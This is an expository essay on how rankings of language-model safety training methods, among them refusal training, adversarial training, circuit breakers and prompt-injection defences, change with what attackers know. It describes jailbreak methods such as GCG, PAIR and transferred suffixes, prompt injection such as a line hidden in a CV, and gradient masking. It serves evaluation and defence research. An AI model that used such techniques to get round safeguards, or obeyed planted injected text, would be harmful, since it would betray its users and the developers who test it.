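# How rankings of safety training methods change with assumed attacker knowledge

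## Safety training methods, attackers and how robustness is scored

Safety training is fine-tuning that makes a language model refuse harmful requests or ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text of every kind, including kinds a public chatbot should not produce. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that such fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them. If they are right, most safety-trained models probably still have inputs that bring the unwanted behaviour back, and a method's robustness depends in practice on how hard those inputs are to find.

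A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text planted in data that a model reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two parties, the model's provider and a user whom the provider cannot trust. Prompt injection involves three, a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted outsider who supplies some of the data. In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant hides a line in a CV so that the employer's screening model gives the CV top marks. The line is not harmful on its face, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help.

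Researchers rank safety training methods by how rarely attacks succeed, and people act on the rankings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that attack success rates are routinely used to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a mitigation has made a system safer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) list safety fine-tuning among the defences against misuse, and want the results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to break one's own system) to feed into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Buyers and regulators who cannot run the attacks themselves rely mostly on the published figures. But method A may beat method B against one class of attacker and lose to it against another (a ranking reversal), so a lab that tested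 with the wrong attacker could deploy the weaker method.

### How the training methods work

Supervised refusal training is the simplest method. Developers collect harmful requests, write or generate a refusal for each, and adjust the model's weights until the refusal becomes the likely reply. Some versions also lower the probability of a harmful reply to the same request. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the loss that makes the refusal more likely the "toward loss" and the one that makes the harmful reply less likely the "away loss". Both also appear in more elaborate methods.

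Preference training works on pairs of answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form, each training example holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y and a rejected answer z. Training widens this gap:

log[ f(y|x) / f₀(y|x) ] − log[ f(z|x) / f₀(z|x) ]

Here f(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y given x, and f₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Dividing by the frozen copy's probabilities keeps the new model close to the old one, which makes it less likely to develop useless behaviour such as refusing everything.

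In safety reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings are based on human judgements in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and on another model's judgements in RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Because the model is trained on its own answers, the training covers answers that nobody wrote in advance, but only for the prompts in the training set.

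In their basic form none of these methods includes an attacker. Adversarial training adds one. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard statement of the idea as a game between two optimisers:

minimise over the weights: the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in T(x) of the loss on (x + δ, y) ]

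The inner maximisation is the attacker, who looks for the worst change δ to the input x. The outer minimisation is the developer, who trains the model to give the right answer y anyway. T(x) is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and much of the difference between the methods lies in what they put into it. (In the language-model versions the attacker usually has a narrower aim than raising the loss, namely to make one particular harmful reply likely.)

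R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) lets the attacker change text. Mazeika and colleagues use a search algorithm called GCG, described below, as the attacker. GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack string against a seven-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow to start afresh for every training batch, so they keep a standing pool of 180 strings. At each of 500 training steps, they draw eight strings from the pool, run five rounds of GCG to improve them against the current model, and train the model on the results with a toward loss and an away loss. They also include some ordinary chat data in the training to keep the model useful. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool for variety.

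CAT trains a language model against attacks on its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word). Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker change those numbers directly, within a small bound, using ten gradient steps. The changed embeddings need not correspond to any real words, so no ordinary user could type the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues hypothesize that robustness to it carries over to attacks that people can type. Training this way is faster, and they calculate that a full R2D2 run takes 299 times as much computation as CAT.

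Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations that pass between a model's layers. Sheshadri and colleagues do this at four layers spread through the model. They reason that a model represents more abstract features there than at the input, so this training might address the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour and not just the wording that triggers it. For jailbreaks, they add the technique to refusal training and embedding-space training, so a model labelled "latent adversarial training" in a comparison may well combine three methods.

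Circuit breakers are also trained without an attacker. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) use one set of texts that evoke harmful processing and another that the model should continue to handle normally. On the harmful set, training penalises any positive similarity between the new model's internal representations and the original model's, until the two are at right angles. On the normal set, it penalises any distance between them. A model that starts on a harmful answer should then become incoherent partway through. Zou and colleagues call the approach attack-agnostic because the representation behind a harmful output is, they argue, independent of the attack that elicited it. This holds only if the model has no other internal route to the same output. Training can only reroute the representations its examples evoke, and Zou and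 colleagues acknowledge that the results depend largely on how precisely the data evoke the right ones.

Training against prompt injection has a different goal, which is for the model to carry on with its task and ignore the planted text. In *StruQ*, Chen and colleagues put the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate slots, divided by reserved tokens that a filter strips out of the data. They then fine-tune the model on examples where the data slot contains extra instructions and the correct answer responds only to the developer's instruction. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) object that this never shows the model what to avoid. SecAlign therefore uses preference training, which teaches the model to prefer the reply to the real instruction over the reply to the planted one. It needs no human labelling because the rule for which answer is right is so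 simple. A successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), varies where in the data the planted text appears and has the model generate both answers itself.

### The main families of attack

Fixed templates are prompts that somebody wrote earlier and shared, with a slot for the request.

Gradient search chooses a string of tokens using the model's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the input would change the output. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG adds a suffix to the request and swaps its tokens one at a time so that the model is more likely to begin its response by complying.

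Attacker-model refinement uses a second language model instead of gradients. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, in which the attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again.

In reinforcement learning attacks, the scores also update the attacker model's weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses both this kind of attack and an evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes mutations of promising prompts.

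Human testers work by trial, error and imagination, and Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 of them through an online competition.

### What "attacker knowledge" can mean

Papers use "attacker knowledge" loosely for four things that can vary separately: what the attacker knows about the defence, what access they have to the model, what feedback they get while building the attack, and what resources they can use.

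An attacker may know nothing about the defence, know its published design, or know every detail of its training. This knowledge lets the attacker build an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires that the attack be built after the defence is completely specified, with no restriction except the threat model (the stated limits on the attacker). If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts and someone has to build a new one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that this work cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own tuning. Both papers are about classifiers, but in other settings too, adaptive attacks take more effort because they need skilled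 labour, whereas anyone can rerun a fixed attack from a file.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the generated text, attackers who also see the model's output probabilities, and white-box attackers, who have the weights, internal states and gradients. They call the middle group black-box, but gray-box seems the better term because most users never see output probabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for everything between full knowledge and almost none, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. A common case in safety training is an attacker who knows which open model a company started from.

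Attackers with the same access can get different amounts of feedback, so two tests labelled "black-box" can differ substantially. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, assumes a black-box attacker who sends one prompt and gets one reply, with no chance to revise. The black-box attackers in *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreak robustness, may observe refusals, rewrite their prompts and try them out on a substitute model first.

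An attacker's budget covers queries, computation, money and working time. Budgets vary widely. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, GCG had about 256,000 queries for each harmful behaviour and PAIR had at most 90. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives rival techniques of the same type equal query budgets, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones risk detection. Nasr and colleagues instead assume ample computing power, since they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence has no real claim to security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Both choices are defensible because they suit different questions. Even if an attacker with enough resources can break every available method, a lab has reason to prefer the one that takes the most resources to break, and only tests with a stated budget can identify it.

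The usual names for attacks fit on these scales roughly as follows.

| Attack | Knowledge of the defence | Access to the target | Feedback from the target | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Text only | None | A few queries |
| Transferred | None needed | Text only; often white-box on another model | None while building | High on the other model, low on the target |
| Gray-box | Partial, or none | Text, sometimes probabilities | Varies | Varies |
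| Unmodified GCG, run on the target | None used | White-box | At every step | Hundreds of thousands of queries |
| Adaptive, black-box | Full design | Text only | Replies | Often high, in labour or queries |
| Adaptive, white-box | Full design | White-box | At every step | High |

A transferred attack is optimised on one model and then used unchanged on another. When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, they built suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. Such an attack can take an enormous amount of computation to produce and still contain no information about the target.

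An attacker can have white-box access without adapting to the defence, or adapt to it without that access. Someone who downloads GCG and runs it unchanged on a defended model has the weights, the gradients and plenty of feedback, but uses no knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that optimisation attacks in defence papers are typically of this sort, and they do not count them as adaptive. A looser definition would, because the search at least optimises its string on the model under test. The stricter definition is more informative, since stock gradient search can fail through gradient masking, where a defence obstructs the search without removing the inputs that defeat the defence. A tester who has read the paper on a defence and rewrites prompts in an ordinary chat window is mounting an adaptive attack without white-box access. NIST defines white-box attacks by full knowledge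 of the system and includes adaptive attacks in that definition, so its terms cover neither case. This does no harm in a worst-case analysis, where the attacker has everything, but most published tests are not worst cases.

Chen and colleagues give the attacker white-box access in their SecAlign tests to find the limits of the defence, though they note that real attackers typically lack such access. Shah and colleagues would give a red team full knowledge of the mitigations to compensate for its limited effort, since a determined outsider may put in far more effort than an internal team can. Testers may therefore estimate a realistic risk even when they grant knowledge that no real attacker has.

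### Attack success rate and the judge

Attack success rate is the fraction of attempted goals on which an attack gets the forbidden behaviour. A lower rate is better for the defender. A goal is one specific thing the attacker wants from the model. HarmBench, a widely used test set from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the rate is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. If an attacker sends 50 prompts in pursuit of one goal and one of them works, the rate is 100 percent if a single success settles the goal, and 2 percent if every prompt counts separately. Testers who run several attacks on the same goals may also report the worst-case attack success rate, which is the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds.

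With thousands of replies to score, testers usually use another model, called the judge, to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge reads the goal and the reply, then returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model for this. They count any attempt at the forbidden behaviour as a success, even malicious code with a bug in it, because otherwise a model could be scored as safe when it was only incompetent.

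Attack success is usually easier to judge for prompt injection, since evaluators check whether the model carried out the planted instruction. If that instruction asks for a set phrase, a simple text search can replace the judge. Evaluators must still decide how to score a response that carries out both the planted instruction and the original task. Chen and colleagues count it as a successful injection in their StruQ tests.

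The judge stands in for a criterion that people may never have written down precisely, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the criterion by describing the threat model behind any success rate in three parts: the true criterion for success, the population of goals from which the test set comes, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including knowledge, access, feedback and budget. If testers attack method A with old templates and method B with a search tuned to its design, the two success rates estimate different quantities. A lower rate for A is then no reason to expect that A would hold up better than B against the tuned search.

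## Why more attacker knowledge can reverse a ranking

An attacker who learns something about a defence can still use every attack that was available before, so in a fair comparison more knowledge can only help. But it may help more against one defence than another. If method A beats method B against ignorant attackers, the ranking reverses against informed ones if A's performance drops more than B's by a margin larger than A's original lead.

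### Nested attackers

Let S(K) be the set of attacks available to someone with knowledge K, and let r(a, M) be the success rate of attack a against method M. The vulnerability of M at K is then

V(M, K) = the maximum, over attacks a in S(K), of r(a, M)

If K′ includes everything in K, then S(K′) contains S(K). A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so V(M, K′) is at least V(M, K) for every method. This holds if the attacker's goals and budget stay the same. An attacker who knows the full design but has only ten queries may well do worse than one who has a million queries and doesn't know the design. Access to weights or output probabilities can count as part of K, since it only adds attacks.

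The inequality constrains each method separately, so it doesn't determine how they rank. Suppose that as the attacker learns more, method A's vulnerability rises from 5 percent to 60 percent and method B's from 20 percent to 35 percent. A starts 15 points ahead, but its vulnerability rises by 40 points more than B's, so it finishes 25 points behind. In general, the order reverses when A's rise exceeds B's by more than A's initial lead. A low starting rate doesn't prevent this and, if anything, leaves more room for vulnerability to rise.

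Nobody can measure V directly. Testers try some attacks and report the best result, which is a lower bound on V. If a second test produces a higher success rate, the tester may have known more or may have searched better with the same knowledge, and you can't tell which from the two rates alone. Many of the field's well-known unexpected results came at least partly from better searching.

### How one method's rate can jump

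Most of what researchers know about the mechanisms comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture with pixel changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier choose the wrong label. The usual attack computes the gradient of the classifier's loss and changes the pixels, within a fixed bound, in the direction that increases the loss.

Gradient masking makes that direction useless. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an unusually clean demonstration. A classifier assigns a score to each label and picks the highest. Multiply all the scores by a large constant and every decision stays the same, so exactly the same pictures fool it. But the probability of the chosen label now rounds to 1, and in the computer's finite arithmetic the gradient of the standard loss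 rounds to zero. They found a published model that had this problem already. Under a gradient attack with the standard loss, it kept 80 percent accuracy. Under the same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, it kept 41 percent. (The model's developers had reported 43 percent, so nobody was misled in this instance.)

Training can also produce masking unintentionally. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied adversarial training against an attacker who takes a single gradient step, a popular method because it takes little compute. A model can do well at this by becoming robust to every small change, or by curving its loss surface so sharply around each picture that a single gradient step doesn't find a damaging change. They compare the second outcome to reward hacking, where a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer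 did not intend. In their tests, the single-step attack reached 19 percent of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary model, but only 7 percent on the adversarially trained model. When they added a small random step before computing the gradient, the trained model's error rate rose from 26.6 percent to 64.8 percent. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3 percent, so this model's gradients were a worse guide to damaging changes than a random direction.

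Overfitting to the training attacks overlaps with masking, and *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) treats masking as a result of it. An overfitted model does much better against the attack used in training than against similar attacks. When Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained a small digit classifier against their random-start attack, it reached over 90 percent accuracy on that attack but 18 percent on a twenty-step one.

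Other defences depend on a secret. Guo and colleagues, whose defence randomly transformed each picture before classifying it, credited much of its strength to the attacker's ignorance of the random choices. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the strongest version to zero accuracy by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which requires knowing only their distribution. They allow that one variant might hold up better if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt the picture. A secret can therefore help a defence, but a leak can change the ranking because it greatly weakens that defence without affecting rivals that have no secrets. Athalye and colleagues would let a defender keep the weights or the random draws secret, but think any convincing test should give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and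 the ability to send queries.

The remaining mechanism is partial coverage, where a developer protects against one type of input but not another. For example, image models trained to resist many tiny pixel changes gain only limited robustness to attacks that use a different measure to limit the size of a change. An attacker who knows which inputs the training covered can directly target the others.

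### When the better informed attack does worse

A white-box attacker can always run a black-box attack. If a white-box test has a lower success rate than a black-box test on a comparable budget, the white-box search has missed inputs that work, and its success rate does not estimate V at full knowledge. Athalye and colleagues treat this result as a warning sign of gradient masking.

One of their cases is thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values and so breaks the gradient. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy under a white-box attack. In their own black-box test, adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67 percent. At least 13 points of the white-box accuracy therefore came from the white-box attack's failure to find adversarial examples that existed. Croce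 and Hein's results include a more extreme case, the defence k-Winners-Take-All. One of their white-box attacks left its accuracy at 79 percent, the same as on clean pictures. A random search that used only the model's output scores reduced it to 20 percent.

A multi-step attack should also beat a single-step one, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed eventually. If either doesn't, the attack may be searching poorly. In their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues add that an attack built for a defence should do substantially better than one that ignores it, and they suspect the adaptive attack when the results are close. A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak, because two poor searches can easily produce similar results.

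### The record from image classifiers

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports an early reversal. Its method trains a model partly on attacks computed on other, fixed models, so the model in training cannot influence how strong those attacks are. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues compared two versions of this method with ordinary single-step training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary training had a lower error rate under a white-box single-step attack (26.6 percent, against 30.0 and 43.3 percent for the ensemble versions) but a higher one under the worst of a series of transferred attacks (40.8 percent, against 34.0 and 33.4 percent).

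Here the attacker with less access overturned the result. Under the nested argument, this could not happen if both figures were true maxima, but they were not. The random-start attack had already shown that the ordinary model's 26.6 percent was an artefact of masking, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found similar error rates for the two methods against stronger white-box attacks. These results suggest that ensemble training was better against transferred attacks and that the two methods did about equally well against fully informed ones.

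They also entered an ensemble-trained model in a 2017 competition where entrants attacked one another's defences. The winner, a different defence, averaged 95.3 percent accuracy across all attacks but fell to 11.8 percent on some of them. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy added random changes to the input of their released model. It kept at least 53.6 percent accuracy against every submitted attack, including those built with that model's weights, and would have won if defences had been ranked by worst-case accuracy instead of average accuracy.

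Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The clearest reversal involved thermometer encoding. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80 percent under attack, compared with about 50 percent for adversarial training alone. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the broken gradient with a smooth approximation, their attack reduced the combined defence's accuracy to 30 percent. They could not push plain adversarial training below the accuracy its developers had claimed. Adding the encoding had therefore made the model less robust, apparently because the attack used in training was too weak to give it difficult examples to learn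 from.

By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included some adaptive attack, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they chose. One was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so that tiny changes to the input make the loss jump. To attack it, Tramèr and colleagues estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random points around each picture. This cut the accuracy of the version with adversarial training from a claimed 50 percent to 0.16 percent, again much worse than adversarial training alone.

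Other cases in the study are less dramatic. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its developers reported 63 percent accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the blending and about 57 percent against one who did, compared with 42.5 percent for the underlying model. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues included the blending in their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, about the same as the underlying model's, and they thought more computation would probably lower it further. Another defence, built on a varied ensemble of models, fell from 48 percent to 26 percent when they just tripled the attack's step size, and then to zero with more steps, restarts and a different search method. Hardly any of that drop required new knowledge about the defence, because the original test had stopped too early.

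Croce and Hein show that unequal testing can account for much of a published ranking. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, and counted a model as wrong on a picture if any of the four succeeded. They tested 49 models from recent papers, and for all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Twenty-five of the models were classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and were tested with the same limit on pixel changes. The table shows the three of these with the highest reported accuracy, along with the model from Madry and colleagues that used plain adversarial training.

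| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% (1st of 25) | 36.5% (17th) |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% (2nd) | 26.9% (22nd) |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% (3rd) | 59.5% (1st) |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.0% (17th) | 44.0% (10th) |

AutoAttack uses no knowledge of the specific defence, so more knowledge cannot explain the new order. The developers had tested their own models with attacks of different strength, so their figures never formed a proper ranking. The new order may not be final either. AutoAttack left a k-Winners-Take-All model with 18.5 percent accuracy, while an attack built for that defence reduced accuracy to almost zero. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, later used it to evaluate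 more than 120 models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy known from any attack, so readers can see both a uniform comparison and the current worst case.

Plain adversarial training remained fairly robust throughout. Testing against attackers with less than full knowledge is still worthwhile. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) measured nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, because a defence that fails against an attacker with the weights might still stop one without them.

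### Why language models are harder to test

With images, testers at least had an efficient search that worked. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple gradient algorithms broke image defences far more effectively than any human could, so the best adaptive attack was usually code that a person wrote and ran. For language models, by contrast, existing automated attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning, and expert humans routinely outperform them.

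Gradient attacks are hard to make work on language models, largely because text is discrete. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes well, such as a slight change to a pixel, but a token can only be swapped for a different token, and the gradient at the old token is a poor guide to the effect of the swap. The space of possible prompts is also vast, and a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

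So a measured attack success rate is probably a looser lower bound for a language model than for an image classifier, and we have no reason to expect it to be equally loose for every training method. The warning sign from the previous section, a white-box attack doing worse than a black-box one, also becomes harder to interpret. It still shows that the search failed, but with text the search may fail even on a model that has no defence.

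In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, for example, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models, the scoring models used in RLHF, by editing a bad reply until it outscored a good one. On a reward model with no adversarial training, HotFlip, a white-box method that uses gradients to choose token swaps, succeeded on 95.3 percent of replies, with an average of 94 edits. Swaps suggested by a separate fill-in-the-blank language model, with no access to gradients, succeeded on 99.3 percent, with an average of 49 edits.

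### Text-scoring and code-search models

Tamber and colleagues chose models that score text because a successful attack on them is easy to define. An attack works if an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one, so no judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Besides token swaps, they tested content injection, where the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence or the user's search query into a text. They then trained models against each kind of attack and tested them on the others.

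The ranking reverses most clearly for rerankers, which re-order an initial list of search results. Training against HotFlip, a white-box gradient attack, reduced its success rate from 97.9 to 88.3 percent and raised the average number of edits from 62 to 178 (a failed attack counts as 512). The success rate of sentence injection barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.8 percent. Training against sentence injection cut that rate to 0.2 percent, but HotFlip then succeeded every time and needed only 52 edits on average. A developer who ranked the two models by a white-box gradient test would choose the one trained against HotFlip. An attacker with no access to the model could then insert an irrelevant sentence to raise a passage's score, and would succeed about a hundred times as often as against the model trained on sentence injection.

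This reversal happens when a training method protects against only some attacks, and the attack that exposes the gap requires less access. Testers using a single scale of attacker knowledge would miss it unless they also tried the simple attacks at the full-knowledge end. But the gap is not inevitable. For reward models, injection training also gave some protection against swaps, and a combination of methods did best or equal best on nearly every attack. For rerankers, the combined model did about as well against injection as the injection-trained model, but was less resistant to HotFlip than the model trained on HotFlip alone.

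The importance of the number of edits is open to dispute. HotFlip succeeded every time against all the retrievers (the models that fetch the initial list), and the combined training only raised the average number of edits required from 16 to 24. Athalye and colleagues would not count that as robustness, because they consider a defence that takes ten seconds to break no more robust than one that takes one second. Tamber and colleagues in effect reply that small budgets make models look misleadingly robust, so they allow a large budget and compare models by the number of edits required. That seems reasonable for comparing training methods, as long as readers don't take a 24-edit average to mean that a model is safe.

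Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, tested whether a defence still works when the attacker can adapt to it. Code-search models rank snippets of code by their similarity to a query. The attack renames variables and functions in an irrelevant snippet, without changing what the code does, until the snippet looks similar to the query. Attacks made on the original model raised similarity by 39.9 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of attacked snippets and ordinary search data. The same attacked snippets now gained only 4.0 points, and search quality was as good as before. When they ran the attack again on the fine-tuned model, the gain was 34.7 points, or 87 percent of the original effect.

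They also fine-tuned a version on attacked snippets alone, and it held up in both tests. The old attack lowered similarity by 22.7 points, and the new one raised it by just 7.1. But the correct snippet appeared in the top five results for only 43 percent of queries, down from 88 percent. This version resisted both attacks better than the mixed version, so the adaptive test did not reverse their order. But the test removed the main reason for preferring the mixed version, which had seemed to offer most of the protection without reducing search quality.

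## Tests with fixed and transferred attacks

In the most common kind of robustness test, the tester assembles a set of attacks once, sends the same set to every defended model, and counts the successes. Wang and colleagues did this when they reran their old attacked snippets on the retrained code-search model.

For language models, some of the prompts are templates that people wrote and shared, and others come from a search run on a different model. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, used both. They combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with 20 kinds of attack, ranging from role-play templates to gradient search. They used the open model Llama-3.1-8B for attacks that needed a model to optimise against, then sent the finished prompts to every model in the comparison. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, used only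 GCG but ran it on 20 models, with 100 requests for each, so every target was tested on the same 2,000 prompts.

These tests are popular partly because they take less computing time. At the 20 minutes per string that Mazeika and colleagues measured, building 2,000 GCG strings takes about four weeks of computing time. A tester who replays the same strings on every defended model spends that time once, rather than once per model. The tests are also easy to repeat, and because every method faces identical prompts, nobody can make their own model look safer by attacking it weakly. For similar reasons, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, uses a fixed set of attacks for its public leaderboard.

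A success in such a test is solid evidence. If a replayed prompt works, anyone who has the prompt can use it, and no later test can overturn that. A failure is much weaker evidence, because it only shows that the model resists these particular prompts, none of which anyone chose with this model in mind. (Nasr and colleagues broke several defences whose developers had reported near-zero attack success rates.)

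### Why suffixes transfer

How informative a low transfer score is depends on why attacks transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this for GCG suffixes on four open models. On each model, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

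Their explanation relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers found by averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix s moves a request p away from refusal:

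push = ⟨a(p), v⟩ − ⟨a(p + s), v⟩

Here v is the refusal direction, a(p) is the model's activation at the end of the prompt, and the angle brackets are the dot product.

A larger push was associated with more successful transfer on all four models. It was the strongest predictor on three of them, while on Vicuna the request's own alignment with the refusal direction was a stronger predictor. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most about 5 percent of the variation. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. When Ball and colleagues altered the search to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. This small gain is some evidence that the push helps to cause success.

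There is less evidence on transfer between models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, worked fairly often on Qwen 2.5, which is easier, and the push again predicted which ones succeeded. So few suffixes built on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2 that the analysis found no significant predictors.

If this account is right, an old suffix works on a new model when it also pushes that model's activations away from refusal. Safety training that rearranges the activations could then make old suffixes useless without making new ones harder to find. Ball and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why some defences do much better against transferred attacks than against direct ones.

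### The choice of source model

The source model is the one on which the attacker builds the attack. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared source models in *Defense That Attacks*. They built attacks on four image classifier designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and tested them on eight larger designs, also in both versions. The table shows the target models' average accuracy on the attacked images, so higher is better for the defender.

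| Source of the attack | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained targets lead by 15 points when the attacks come from standard models, but trail by 13 when the attacks come from adversarially trained models. The ranking reverses even though the attacker knows nothing about the target in either case.

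Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes models rely on features such as an animal's head and legs, while standard models rely more on local texture. Different robust models would then rely on the same features, so an attack that disrupts those features would work on all of the models. The researchers support this with maps of which pixels influenced a decision, but they discuss only a few examples.

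The reversal was probably this large partly because they trained the robust models against pixel changes of up to 2 on a 255-point scale but attacked them with changes of up to 16. A direct attack with changes of only 5 reduced most of these models to between 4 and 13 percent accuracy, so at 16 there was little robustness left for a good source to overcome. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy somewhat on clean pictures, which may account for part of the deficit in the bottom row.

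The choice of source matters for language models too. Wertheizer and colleagues tested GCG suffixes from each of 19 models on the others. Zephyr looks safer than Starling against suffixes from OpenChat, which succeeded on 57 percent of requests to Zephyr and 78 percent to Starling. The ranking reverses with suffixes from Orca-2, which succeeded on 57 percent for Zephyr and 34 percent for Starling. OpenChat and Starling have almost identical internal representations, and OpenChat's suffixes worked on Starling about as well as Starling's own did (75 percent). An attack developed on such a similar model is nearly a white-box attack, even though the attacker develops it without access to the target.

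Using many sources helps, but the tester must still decide how to combine their results, and that choice can change the ranking. The attack success rate averaged over the 18 other sources is about 48 percent for Starling and 56 percent for Zephyr. With the most damaging source for each model, the rate is 78 percent for Starling and 67 percent for Zephyr.

The choice of source affects the ranking less when targets differ greatly. From every source, at least 60 percent of attacks succeeded against NeuralChat and at most 1 percent against Llama-3, so any source would have ranked the two in the same order. Safety training methods applied to the same base model often have much closer scores.

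### AnchorRep, a defence against transfer

AnchorRep is a training method aimed specifically at transferred attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues suspected that attacks transfer because different models represent harmful prompts in similar ways, so they trained the defended model to represent them differently from a second, frozen model, the anchor. They measure similarity with a standard quantity called centred kernel alignment:

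CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂) )

K₁ is a table of the similarities, after centring, between the first model's representations of each pair of prompts, and K₂ is the same table for the second model. The trace, tr, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Training reduces CKA on only 30 harmful prompts, without attack strings, and further loss terms keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones normally.

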